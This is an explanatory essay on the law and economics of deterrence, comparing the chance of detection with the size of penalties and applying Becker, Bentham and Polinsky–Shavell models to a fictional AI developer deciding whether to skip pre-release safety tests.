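# Chance of detection versus size of penalty in corporate safety regulation, and its application to AI developers

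## What deters a firm: the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty

Deterrence is the effect that the threat of a penalty has on people or firms that might otherwise break a rule. Its strength depends on how likely a penalty is to follow a violation and how large the penalty is. Governments can make a penalty more likely by hiring inspectors, protecting employees who report violations and requiring outside examinations, or they can raise the maximum fine. Writers on punishment have disagreed since the eighteenth century about which deters more, usually with individual criminals in mind. Legislators now face the same choice when they write safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (several US state laws define them by how much computation the training takes).

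Suppose the law requires an AI developer to test the final version of each model for dangerous capabilities before release, such as the ability to help someone break into a power company's network. The final version is ready, the tests would take weeks, and an earlier version passed them. The developer could release now and write its safety report as if the earlier tests covered the final version. Probably nobody outside the company would ever know. Some companies would run the tests anyway, because their staff believe in them or because a scandal would do too much damage. When those motives are too weak, the decision depends on the legal consequences the company expects.

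### Terms

A company's *gain* (g) is what it saves or earns by breaking a rule. *Severity* (f) is the size of the penalty an authority imposes after proving a violation, and a *statutory cap* is the highest penalty the law allows. *Detection probability* (p) is the chance that an authority discovers, proves and penalises the violation. The *expected sanction* is p multiplied by f, the average cost of violating. A firm that cares only about money, and treats a one-in-five chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $200 million, breaks the rule whenever g is larger than pf. The standard model of enforcement, which *Certainty of Punishment* applies to regulations as well as crimes, also assumes that the firm knows p and f before it acts. This assumption is strong when a law is new and nobody has paid a fine under it.

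*Specific deterrence* is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the later conduct of the firm that received it, and *general deterrence* is the effect on other firms. Earnhart (2004), in *Factors Shaping Corporate Environmental Performance*, applied this distinction to polluting plants and attributed specific deterrence to past inspections and penalties at a particular plant. Economists treat a fine already paid as a sunk cost, which changes the firm's later conduct only if the firm now expects closer scrutiny or a bigger fine. General deterrence also requires other firms to learn of the penalty. Researchers on a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began by asking whether companies even hear about severe penalties given to others in their industry.

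*Liability* is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and injured people usually enforce it by suing. *Regulation* sets out in advance what a firm must do, and an authority can penalise a breach even if nobody has been harmed. Polinsky and Shavell's (2008) survey of the economics, *law, public enforcement of*, gives the example of a chemical tank. The state can penalise the owner for keeping chemicals in a substandard tank, or it can wait and penalise the spill if the tank ruptures. The survey also explains why lawsuits alone are not enough. Victims who know who harmed them will bring that information to court, but when they do not know, as with many breaches of environmental and safety rules, public investigators may have to find out. The skipped tests are an extreme case because they have no victim until something goes wrong.

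A *third-party audit* is an examination of a firm's compliance by an outside body, and *self-reporting* is a firm's disclosure of its own violation or incident to the authority. Both are ways for the authority to learn what a firm has done, so they can affect p, the chance of being caught.

### From a violation to a penalty

In ordinary speech "detection" means noticing, and noticing is only the start. In the case of the skipped tests, someone has to notice that they never took place: an inspector, an employee, a customer whose own tests give a different result. Put the chance of that at 50%. The authority then has to trace the problem to this developer and this omission, which is not automatic when companies build products on one another's models. Say 80%. It has to prove the violation to the standard that a court requires, while the developer holds most of the records. Say 70%. Having proved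 it, the authority must still impose a penalty, when it could settle for a warning or a promise to do better. Say 70% again. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so they multiply:

0.50 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.196

A developer that puts the chance of somebody noticing at 50% therefore faces only about a 20% chance of a penalty. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) uses p in much the same sense, to mean the share of all offences that end in a conviction. People who talk loosely about "raising detection" often mean only the 50% chance of somebody noticing.

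A large accident is hard to miss, so if the state waits for one, the difficulty shifts to tracing it to one model and proving that the missing tests would have prevented it.

Polinsky and Shavell explain that wrongful penalties weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do, because a firm compares the fine it expects if it violates the rules with the fine it expects if it complies. If a developer had about a 20% chance of a penalty for skipping tests, but a 5% chance even if it ran them all, skipping them would raise its risk by only about 15 percentage points.

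### An invented firm

Attaching amounts of money to these probabilities helps show how they affect a decision. The firm in this example is fictional, and all its figures, including the four percentages above, are invented and are not estimates of any real developer's position.

A hypothetical firm has assets of $3 billion. Skipping a safety measure saves it $200 million and raises the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage to others by 0.5 percentage points. *Expected harm* (h) is the probability of an accident times the damage it would do to others, so skipping the measure raises expected harm by 0.005 × $100 billion, or $500 million. That is more than the firm saves, but without some legal consequence the firm still comes out ahead, because the harm falls on other people.

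Suppose the fine is $500 million, a sixth of everything the firm owns. At a detection probability of 19.6%, the expected sanction is $98 million, less than half of the $200 million gain, so a firm that considers only money will skip the tests. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be $200 million divided by 0.196, or about $1.02 billion. If the law caps fines below that, the violation remains profitable on average.

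The authority could instead improve one of the four steps. The table shows the effect of making each step certain while the other three stay the same.

| Step made certain | Detection probability | Fine that cancels the $200 million gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.6% | $1.02 billion |
| Someone notices | 39.2% | $510 million |
| The authority traces it to the firm | 24.5% | $816 million |
| The authority proves it | 28.0% | $714 million |
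| The authority imposes a penalty | 28.0% | $714 million |

Noticing has the most room for improvement because it starts lowest. But even if an inspectorate noticed every violation, p would stay under 40%, so one that then loses cases or settles them for a warning deters much less than you would expect from its inspection figures. The table also treats the steps as independent, which they may not be. For example, a developer that keeps few records makes its violation both harder to notice and harder to prove.

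Liability is limited by what the firm can pay. If the accident happens, the firm will face claims of $100 billion with assets of $3 billion, so at least 97% of the damage will go unpaid. Economists call a firm *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause. The prospect of a lawsuit deters such a firm too little. A penalty for the omission itself can be far smaller than $100 billion and still match what is at stake, because the omission adds only $500 million of expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell count this among the advantages of penalising dangerous acts when the parties have limited assets.

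### Beccaria, Bentham and Becker

The view that detection matters more than severity dates back to at least 1764, when the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria wrote in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that "crimes are more effectually prevented by the certainty than the severity of punishment." He reasoned that people fear even a small punishment if they cannot avoid it, but the hope of escape dispels their fear of a greater one, especially when they have seen others go free.

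Beccaria's other arguments against severity also apply fairly well to firms. He argued that harsh punishments lead offenders to commit new crimes to avoid the penalty for the old one. A firm might similarly destroy its test records because the fine for a skipped test could ruin it. Beccaria also thought that people grow used to harshness, and that laws which are too cruel end up either repealed or unenforced. If he was right about enforcement, p and f are not independent. A regulator whose only penalty is a ruinous fine may hesitate to impose it, in which case raising f lowers p.

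Jeremy Bentham argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that the less certain a punishment is, the larger it must be. *The Rationale of Punishment* (1830) gives the example of an offence that brings a profit of £10 and has a one in two chance of being punished. A punishment worth £10 then weighs on the offender like a certain loss of £5, so it has to rise to £20. The $1.02 billion fine for the invented firm was calculated the same way, by dividing the profit by the chance of punishment. Bentham also warned that a capped punishment fails as soon as the profit exceeds the cap. He added that where an offender has probably committed the same offence before without detection, the punishment must outweigh the profit of those earlier offences as well. A developer that skipped the tests on five models, and is fined only for the one that was discovered, may still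 have gained much more than it lost.

Bentham agreed with Beccaria that greater certainty would permit milder punishment, but they disagreed about whether a larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance of it. By Bentham's arithmetic, a 20% chance of a $1 billion fine and a 40% chance of a $500 million fine are equal threats. Beccaria's psychology implies that the 40% chance should deter more, because it leaves a firm less hope of escaping punishment.

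Sverdlik, in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780* (2025), points out that both writers worked when there was virtually no evidence about the effects of punishment, and that they often reasoned from general beliefs about the minds of potential criminals. He also cautions that other people heavily edited *The Rationale of Punishment*, partly by way of a French translation, so its wording may not be Bentham's own. The rule itself is Bentham's, since it also appears in his 1789 book.

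Bentham argued that all people calculate, but that the desire for money is the passion most given to calculation. This suggests that his theory of deterrence should suit commercial offences, including those by firms. But a firm is made up of people with separate interests. A manager who skips safety tests this quarter may have left by the time the firm is fined, and Bentham thought that delay weakens a punishment. After Bentham, economists largely neglected the subject until Becker turned the trade-off between the chance of detection and the size of the penalty into a general model of crime and enforcement. He presented his work as a revival of what Beccaria and Bentham had begun.

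### Two claims and the evidence for them

One disputed claim is that detection deters firms more than severity does. Testing it requires a common scale, and the usual one is percentage change. On that scale, a 10% rise in the chance of a penalty should cut violations by more than a 10% rise in its size. Both changes raise the expected penalty by the same amount, so a firm that considered only the expected penalty would respond to them equally. Any difference must come from something else, such as the firm's attitude to risk or how its managers form beliefs. The comparison also leaves out the money and time each change requires. Parliament can double a maximum fine by changing a number, while doubling the chance of a penalty may take years of hiring inspectors.

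Even if the chance of being caught deters firms in general more than the size of the penalty does, it does not follow that the same is true of AI developers. It follows even less from research on street crime, which provides much of the support for certainty over severity and includes the work that the criminologist Daniel Nagin has reviewed. A factory inspector can visit thousands of similar plants and knows what a broken guard rail looks like, whereas there are few frontier AI developers, the rules for them are recent, and most of the evidence of a violation is on their own computers.

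The evidence comes from economic theory, surveys and randomised studies. Theory predicts what a firm would do given certain aims and beliefs, but it doesn't show whether real firms have them. Surveys come closest to separating the effect of the chance of being caught from that of the size of the penalty. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, explain that the separate effects are hard to measure because researchers need to know what firms believe about each. They gave hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act. Researchers can set both the chance and the penalty in such scenarios, but they learn only what managers say they would do. Randomised studies, which assign inspections or different kinds of auditor to firms by chance, give the best evidence of cause and effect. However, inspectors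 also explain rules and point out hazards, so a fall in violations after a visit may not come from fear of a penalty, and researchers can't easily assign large fines at random.

Observational studies measure how firms respond to real fines and publicity, and can detect effects on neighbouring firms that were not fined. Their weakness is that regulators tend to inspect firms they already suspect, and official records contain only the violations that somebody found. More inspection can therefore raise the number of recorded violations while the true number falls. For AI developers, the only evidence so far is the text of new laws and a small number of incidents. These show what penalties are available and how each incident came to light, but there are too few cases to estimate how developers respond to a change in either the chance of detection or the size of the penalty.

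## Economic theory: when to raise the fine and when to raise detection

Economic theory does not automatically favor detection over severity. In the basic model, the cheapest way to deter a firm is to set the fine as high as the firm can pay and spend little on catching violators. That result depends on assumptions about firms, courts and managers. Relaxing some of them strengthens the case for more detection, while relaxing others shows only that the fine should be lower. Arguments for certainty of punishment over severity often fail to distinguish between these two conclusions.

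### The best fine when the chance of detection is fixed

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, start with an authority that penalises every violation. A firm then breaks the rule only if the amount it saves by doing so, g, is larger than the fine, f. Society gains g and loses the harm, h (the expected harm, if the violation only creates a risk). The fine is neither a gain nor a loss to society, since it moves money from the firm to the state. If the fine equals h, the firm breaks the rule only when g is larger than h, which is when the violation is a net gain to society.

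When the authority penalises only a fraction p of violations, the firm compares g with pf. To make pf equal to h, the fine has to be

f* = h / p

where the asterisk marks the best value. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a violation that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of a penalty. The best fine is $4,000, because a quarter of $4,000 is $1,000. They trace the formula to Bentham, although his £10 example divided the offender's profit by the chance of punishment, where this formula divides the harm.

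Setting the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection helps an authority that doesn't know what a safety measure costs. A firm facing an expected fine of h will take every measure that costs less than the harm it prevents. At a detection probability of 19.6%, the $1.02 billion fine from the previous section cancels the invented firm's $200 million saving, but matching the full $500 million of expected harm requires a fine of $2.55 billion.

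Not everyone accepts that a firm's savings from breaking the law should count as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell reply that leaving these savings out of the model would mainly mean that society would want more deterrence, perhaps complete deterrence, and so both a higher fine and more detection.

Safety regulation usually penalises a firm only if it falls short of a required standard, so the fine doesn't need to be exact. Suppose a precaution costs $700 and prevents $1,000 of harm, and the chance of a penalty is again 25%. Any fine above $2,800 will persuade the firm to take the precaution. If the authority makes no mistakes, a much larger fine does no damage, because a firm that complies never pays it. An authority that is unsure of the right figure should therefore choose a higher one.

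The state also spends money on imposing each fine, and the violator should pay for that too. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) gives the example of a polluter who does $10,000 of harm, has a 50% chance of paying, and costs the state $3,000 to fine. The best fine is $23,000, which is double the harm plus the $3,000. It excludes the fixed cost of testing the water, because the state would have paid that anyway.

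### Choosing the fine and the chance of detection together

So far p has been fixed. Becker made it something that society chooses and pays for. Let e be spending on enforcement and p(e) the detection probability that it buys, with each extra dollar buying less than the one before. If z(g) describes how gains are spread across firms, social welfare is

W = ∫ (g − h) z(g) dg − e

with the integral running over all gains above pf, since those are the firms that violate the rule. The authority chooses e and f to make W as large as possible. Let w be the most a firm can pay.

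Suppose the fine is below w. The authority can raise it and cut spending on detection so that the expected fine, pf, stays the same. No firm changes its conduct, and the state saves money. The authority can repeat this until the fine reaches w. In the 1998 example, it moves from a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection to a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. The expected fine is $1,000 either way, but the authority needs far fewer inspectors.

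Becker noticed that if offenders respond only to the expected fine, pf, society does best with a chance of detection, p, close to zero and a very high fine, f. He set no formal limit on the fine, and later economists concluded that the best fine is the largest feasible one. Many of them thought this conclusion unrealistic and looked for reasons it might fail.

The model also implies that the authority should let some harmful violations go. Imagine that p is high enough for pw to equal h. The firms only just deterred are those whose savings almost equal the harm, so society would lose next to nothing if they violated the rule. A slightly lower p would let them do so and would save enforcement money. The authority should keep cutting until the last dollar spent on detection prevents exactly a dollar of net harm:

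(h − pw) × (extra violations deterred per dollar) = 1

The left side can equal 1 only if the harm, h, is larger than the expected fine, pw. The best expected fine is therefore below the harm, which Polinsky and Shavell call underdeterrence.

In this model, a risk-neutral firm (one that cares only about the average outcome) responds the same way to a doubled chance of detection as to a doubled fine. Doubling the fine costs less, so raising the fine is the better option. Polinsky and Shavell applied this reasoning to real regulators, observing that fines for corporate breaches of health and safety rules were often tiny compared with the firms' assets, and that governments could raise the fines, cut enforcement and keep deterrence where it was. They also thought deterrence was probably too low in many areas. One estimate they cite, published in 1989, put monetary sanctions on corporations at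 33% of the harm on average, though it left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

Becker corrected Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment must be larger. The rule holds when the chance of detection is fixed. When the authority chooses both the chance of detection and the penalty, they often move in the same direction, because a more harmful violation justifies both more spending on detection and a higher penalty. If skipping a dangerous-capability test is among the worst violations a developer can commit, this reasoning supports spending more on detecting it and raising the penalty.

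### When certainty outweighs severity

Becker knew that judges commonly believed the chance of conviction to matter more than the sentence, and he asked what would have to be true of offenders for the judges to be right. An offender with income Y from the offence, who values money according to a function U, expects

EU = p U(Y − f) + (1 − p) U(Y)

A 1% rise in p lowers this by 1% of p[U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. A 1% rise in f lowers it by about 1% of p f U′(Y − f), where U′ is the value of one more dollar. Certainty therefore has the larger effect only if

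[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

For a higher chance of detection to deter more than a proportionally equal increase in the fine, the average dollar of the fine must matter more to the offender than the last dollar. This is true for fines of every size only if each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, which economists call a preference for risk. An offender with this preference fears a 20% chance of losing $500 million more than a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. A risk-averse offender, who would pay to avoid uncertainty, fears the 10% chance of losing $1 billion more, and so responds more to the size of the fine.

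Becker's evidence that offenders prefer risk came from work on seven serious crimes, such as robbery, burglary and car theft, in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment. This is weak evidence for a claim about firms, and the inference is close to circular because the preference for risk is deduced from the response it is supposed to explain. The data could look the same if offenders had a poor idea of how long sentences were. Becker also argued that good policy would keep offenders in the range where they prefer risk, but that argument applies to punishments that impose a net loss on society, as prison does. For fines, his analysis still favoured a probability of conviction close to zero.

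Limited liability gives a firm a reason to act as if it preferred risk, even if nobody in it does. Its owners can lose only what they have put into the firm, so they pay the fine or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. Take the invented firm, with assets of $3 billion, and compare a 10% chance of a $2 billion fine with a 5% chance of a $4 billion fine. If the firm could pay either fine in full, each would cost it $200 million on average. But it can't pay $4 billion, so the larger fine costs it an average of only 5% of $3 billion, or $150 million, and the smaller, likelier fine deters it more.

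Limited liability makes a firm act as if it likes risk only when a fine could exceed its assets. If it can pay the fines in full, a risk-neutral firm treats p and f alike, as in the basic model. Debt lowers the limit for the owners. If the invented firm had borrowed $2 billion of its $3 billion, its shareholders would have only $1 billion to lose, and any part of a fine above that would fall on the lenders. Limited liability therefore supports the view that certainty outweighs severity only for firms that are poor, deep in debt or facing enormous fines.

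### What the firm can pay

Of all the reasons why a high fine can't stand in for detection, limited assets is the simplest, and it clearly supports more detection. A fine deters only if pf is at least g, and f can't usefully exceed w. Deterrence is therefore impossible unless

p ≥ g / w

For the invented firm, that minimum is $200 million divided by $3 billion, or about 6.7%. If the chance of somebody noticing the skipped tests were 13% instead of 50%, with the other steps unchanged, the detection probability would be about 5%, and the fine that cancels the gain would be $4 billion. The firm has only $3 billion to lose, so skipping the tests would still be profitable on average, however large the fine.

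| Detection probability | Fine that cancels the $200 million gain | Fine that equals the $500 million expected harm | What the firm can pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $4.0 billion | $10.0 billion | Neither |
| 6.7% | $3.0 billion | $7.5 billion | Only the smaller fine |
| 10% | $2.0 billion | $5.0 billion | Only the smaller fine |
| 16.7% | $1.2 billion | $3.0 billion | Both |
| 19.6% | $1.02 billion | $2.55 billion | Both |

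The probability of detection has to exceed 6.7% to deter this violation, and has to reach 16.7% (h divided by w) before the firm can be made to bear the full expected harm. An authority that knew the firm's saving could set the probability just above 6.7%. In practice it faces many firms whose costs it can't see, and deterring one that would save $450 million by skipping the same measure takes a detection probability of 15%. Because of the underdeterrence result, though, the best p in the basic model is below 16.7%, by an amount that depends on what detection costs.

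These thresholds assume, as Polinsky and Shavell do, that the firm can't use the money it saved to pay the fine. Adding the $200 million to the firm's assets lowers the first threshold to 6.25%. The firm's size affects the threshold far more. A company with $100 billion to lose would be deterred from the same violation at any detection probability above 0.2%, so limited assets are a weak reason to add inspectors when the developer is very rich.

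A statutory cap on fines can limit what a rich firm stands to lose, just as a lack of assets limits what a poor firm can lose. If the law capped the fine at $400 million, the authority would need a detection probability of 50% to deter a violation that gains the firm $200 million. With a cap below $200 million, even certain detection would fail, and deterrence would require a higher cap or some other penalty. A high ratio g/w is therefore a reason to raise detection when the firm's assets limit the fine, but it can be a reason to raise the fine when the limit is set by statute.

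The argument for the highest possible fine weakens further when firms differ in wealth. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest, and may be below the wealth of most. One reason is that an authority may need a fairly high chance of detection to deter firms that can pay little. At that chance of detection, a fine that takes only part of a richer firm's wealth is enough to deter it.

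### Dislike of risk

A risk-averse firm is worse off with a small chance of a ruinous fine than with a larger chance of a moderate one, even if it would pay the same amount on average. Polinsky and Shavell count this as a loss in social welfare. They conclude that the more people dislike risk, the better it is to use a lower fine and a higher chance of detection, even though the extra detection costs money.

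This supports more detection, but for a reason that has little to do with deterrence. Becker's result implies that a risk-averse firm responds more to the size of the fine than to the chance of being caught. The authority raises detection only to spare violators from bearing risk, which may not persuade a legislator who cares little about the burden on firms that skip safety tests. In addition, a firm that complies with a safety standard bears no risk as long as the authority makes no mistakes. For such standards, Polinsky and Shavell find that the highest possible fine is again best, whether or not firms are risk-averse.

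Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, reopened the question for acts that society would like to prevent altogether. Since people's wealth is limited and detection is expensive, some of them will violate the rule anyway and bear the risk of a fine. In his example everyone has a wealth of 12 units and the act does 1 unit of harm. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 units from it, and the tenth would gain 1. If they are indifferent to risk, the best policy is the maximum fine of about 12 with a detection probability of 0.83%. If they dislike risk, the answer depends on how quickly the cost of detection rises:

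- When detection stays cheap, the authority should raise the probability to 3.94%, nearly five times as high, and keep the maximum fine. That deters everybody, so nobody bears any risk.
- When the cost climbs steeply, the best fine drops to 9.84, although people could pay about 11.9, and the probability drops too, to 0.6%.

Risk aversion can therefore justify more detection, a lower fine, or less of both. Kaplow also noted that it doesn't justify very low fines, because raising them slightly would add only a trivial amount of risk.

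Much of this may not apply to companies. Shareholders who own small stakes in many firms have little reason to fear a fine on any one of them, though a founder with most of her wealth in a single company might fear one a great deal.

### Lesser and graver violations

If every violation carries the maximum fine, a firm that has already committed one has no reason to avoid a worse one. If filing a safety report late carried the same fine as skipping the tests and inventing the results, a developer about to miss the deadline would risk no larger fine by inventing the results instead. Economists use the term *marginal deterrence* for giving violators a reason to choose the less harmful act.

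Polinsky and Shavell analyse a version of the problem in which each offender can commit either a minor or a serious violation. The fine for the serious one should still take everything the offender has. The fine for the minor one should be lower than its harm divided by p, the chance of detection, so that some people who would have committed the serious violation commit the minor one instead. The drawback is that more people will commit minor violations.

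Marginal deterrence is mainly an argument for lower fines on lesser violations, and leaves the fine for the gravest ones at the maximum. An authority can also raise the expected penalty for a graver act relative to a lesser one by working harder to detect it, as when police put more effort into finding kidnappers who kill. But this requires looking for the two separately, and an inspector who examines a developer's test records will come across missing paperwork and missing tests in the same visit.

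When one inspection uncovers several kinds of violation, the authority has to set p high enough for the worst of them. The same p applies to the minor ones, so they no longer need the maximum fine. At a detection probability of 10%, a paperwork breach that does $1 million of harm calls for a fine of $10 million, not $3 billion. Polinsky and Shavell call this general enforcement. It is one of the better arguments for fines that rise with harm. Under it, small breaches face moderate fines and more detection than they would justify on their own.

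### Wrongful penalties

Legal errors change the condition for violating. Polinsky and Shavell write the chance that the authority wrongly clears a violator it has examined as ε_A, and the chance that it wrongly penalises a compliant firm it has examined as ε_C. The firm violates if

g > (1 − ε_A − ε_C) p f

Here p is only the probability that the authority examines the firm. The detection probability used for the invented firm already accounts for violations that the authority fails to prove, but not for wrongful penalties. If a compliant firm has a 2% chance (q) of paying the fine anyway, the invented firm's minimum detection probability rises from 6.7% to 8.7%.

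If a firm is risk-neutral and p is fixed, the authority should respond to error by raising the fine to make up for the lost deterrence. If the authority controls both p and the fine, the maximum fine is still best. Once the fine equals everything the firm owns, the authority can strengthen deterrence only by widening the gap between p and q. More detection therefore helps only if it is accurate. If the authority accepted weaker proof and this raised both p and q by three percentage points, deterrence would be no stronger.

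Polinsky and Shavell think the best fine may be substantially lower when firms are risk-averse, because the possibility of an undeserved fine burdens compliant firms, which usually outnumber violators. A firm may also spend too much on compliance to avoid being fined by mistake. For example, an AI developer unsure how an authority will judge its tests might repeat them long after they had stopped revealing anything.

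### When a bigger fine lowers the chance of paying it

The argument for the maximum fine depends on p staying the same when f rises. But p falls if firms respond to a higher fine by spending more on hiding violations. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) models offenders who can pay to reduce their chance of being caught. This spending is socially wasteful, so the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best.

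Suppose the invented firm faces a $1.5 billion fine and a 10% chance of detection, so its expected sanction is $150 million. The legislature doubles the fine to $3 billion, and the firm responds by keeping fewer records of its tests. If the chance of detection falls to 6%, the expected sanction still rises, to $180 million. If it falls to 4%, the expected sanction drops to $120 million and the new law deters less than the old one. Doubling a fine weakens deterrence whenever concealment more than halves the chance of paying it. Polinsky and Shavell also let the chance of detection fall as the fine rises, and found that the best fine could be either higher or lower than it would be without that effect.

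Concealment is therefore a reason for caution about raising the fine, but it doesn't by itself show that the authority should spend more on detection. If firms can easily hide violations, extra inspectors may find little. Detection that is hard to evade would help, such as requiring developers to deposit their test records with an outside body before release. A high fine would then be less likely to weaken deterrence by encouraging concealment.

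Judges and juries can also lower p. Becker, crediting a colleague, mentioned that they may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) models this effect. If a court must acquit whenever it has a reasonable doubt, a larger penalty makes conviction less likely, and setting every penalty at the maximum may encourage crime. Andreoni concludes that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence, which supports lower fines for lesser violations. More inspectors wouldn't solve the problem, because it arises after the violation has been detected. The effect may be weaker for the civil penalties that regulators usually impose, since these don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but officials who hesitate to bankrupt a company could have a similar effect.

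Firms also fight large fines harder, for example by hiding assets, which makes the fines more expensive to impose. Polinsky and Shavell show that this lowers the optimal fine. This result is not in itself a reason to raise the chance of detection.

### Managers who don't pay the fine

Shareholders pay a company's fine, but a manager decides whether to run the safety tests. In the simplest case, this makes no difference to deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a firm facing an expected fine equal to the harm has every reason to supervise its employees and write contracts that discourage violations. It can pass the penalty on to them through bonuses, pay and dismissal.

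But managers have limited assets too. Suppose a manager earns a $1 million bonus by releasing a model on time, and the worst the firm can do to her later is dismiss her, which would cost her $5 million. As with the firm, there is a minimum detection probability, and she gains by skipping the tests unless the chance of dismissal is at least 20%. Tripling the firm's fine doesn't change that figure, because the firm can't take more from her than she has to lose. Polinsky and Shavell consider personal criminal liability and prison for such cases, even when the firm can pay its own fine.

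Coffee (1980), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, argued that fines are an inefficient way to deter crime by organisations and that the law should concentrate on the individual who makes the decision. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul To Damn*, argued for punishing both the individual and the firm. The later position fits the model better, because if only the employee were liable, the firm could profit from violations whose penalties the employee couldn't pay.

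This reasoning supports personal penalties and, where those are unavailable, more detection, since a manager who can lose only her job responds to the chance of losing it. It does not justify a lower fine on the firm. Heavy penalties on the firm can, however, reduce internal detection. Polinsky and Shavell cite Arlen's work on companies that have a reason not to monitor their employees, because they would be liable for what they discovered and reported.

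Firms and managers act on what they believe about the chance and size of a penalty. Raising the fine has a practical advantage here, because the maximum is printed in the statute while a firm can only guess at its chance of being fined. Polinsky and Shavell consider a case in which an authority raises the probability of a penalty from 10% to 15%, but people take at least a year to recognize the change. During that year, the authority pays for the extra enforcement but may get little extra deterrence.

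## Economic theory: combining liability, audits and self-reporting

A firm that causes an accident faces lawsuits as well as fines. If victims could always win and the firm could always pay, a developer would run the tests without being told to, because skipping them would save it $200 million but cause $500 million of expected harm.

But the invented firm is judgment-proof, with only $3 billion to lose, so the extra half-point chance of an accident adds only

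0.5% × $3 billion = $15 million

to what the firm expects to pay its victims. That is 3% of the expected harm. Even after allowing for it, the firm is $185 million better off if it skips the tests.

### Firms that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how limited assets change a firm's conduct. Let x be what the firm spends on care, a(x) the resulting chance of an accident, D the damage, and w, as before, the most the firm can pay. The best level of care for society minimizes x + a(x)D, but a firm with less than D to lose minimizes x + a(x)w. If its assets are very low, it takes no care, and above that level its care rises with its assets. It also takes on risks it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage because it has only $100 million to lose. The invented firm would need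 assets of $40 billion before fear of its victims' claims made the tests worth $200 million to it.

These figures assume *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers proper. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1% with the tests and 1.5% without them (both figures are again invented). Under strict liability, testing cuts the firm's expected payments from $45 million to $30 million. Under negligence, testing cuts them from $45 million to nothing, and a firm with about $13.3 billion would find the tests worthwhile. Shavell shows that, in general, firms start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. However, negligence requires the court to decide what proper care was, whereas Polinsky and Shavell note that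 strict liability requires the state to know only the harm.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* disputes the ranking. Shavell treated care as effort, but this paper argues that if care costs money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence does. Money a firm spends on tests is no longer available to compensate its victims, so testing effectively costs slightly less for a firm that an accident would bankrupt. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) acknowledges this effect but notes that it shrinks as accidents become less likely. For the invented firm, with a 1% chance of an accident, the effect is worth about $2 million.

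### Safety rules and lawsuits together

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

Liability often has an advantage over regulation because a developer usually knows its own model better than any official does. A regulator that can't tell safe firms from dangerous ones has to set a single standard, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. But officials sometimes know more, as when an intelligence agency has a better idea than any developer of who may be trying to break into power companies.

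The $15 million figure holds only if victims are certain to sue and win. In practice, they may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or each may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If the chance of a successful claim were 30%, the invented firm's extra liability would fall to $4.5 million. Even a company able to pay the whole $100 billion would expect to pay only $150 million (30% × 0.5% × $100 billion) for skipping the tests, which is less than it saves. Courts would have to multiply the damages to make up for the claims that fail, as the h/p rule does for fines.

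Liability has an advantage in running costs because it is used only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to be funded every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's 2005 paper cites a consultancy's estimate that victims in the United States received only 42% of what defendants paid.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models firms that face both lawsuits and safety rules. Firms differ in how much damage they could do. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range. A firm takes the level of care the rule requires or the level its potential liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. The most dangerous firms may therefore do more than the rule requires, and the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without lawsuits.

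In his numerical example, each firm could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of damage. If regulation is the only control, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows how this changes once firms are liable too.

| Firms' assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Which works better alone | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that take more care because of the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
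| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of damage |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of damage |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All of them |

In the last row, liability is so weak that adding it to regulation achieves nothing. Liability is even weaker for the hypothetical AI developer, which can pay only 3% of the damage it might do, while even the most dangerous firms in that row could pay 60%.

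Lawsuits can still help a little to deter such a developer. The model does not show otherwise, because it assumes that every firm obeys the standard. (Shavell thought that imperfect enforcement would make no essential difference.) If obedience depends on the expected sanction, liability adds to the deterrent effect of the fine. With $15 million of liability, the fine needed to cancel the invented firm's gain falls from $1.02 billion to about $944 million.

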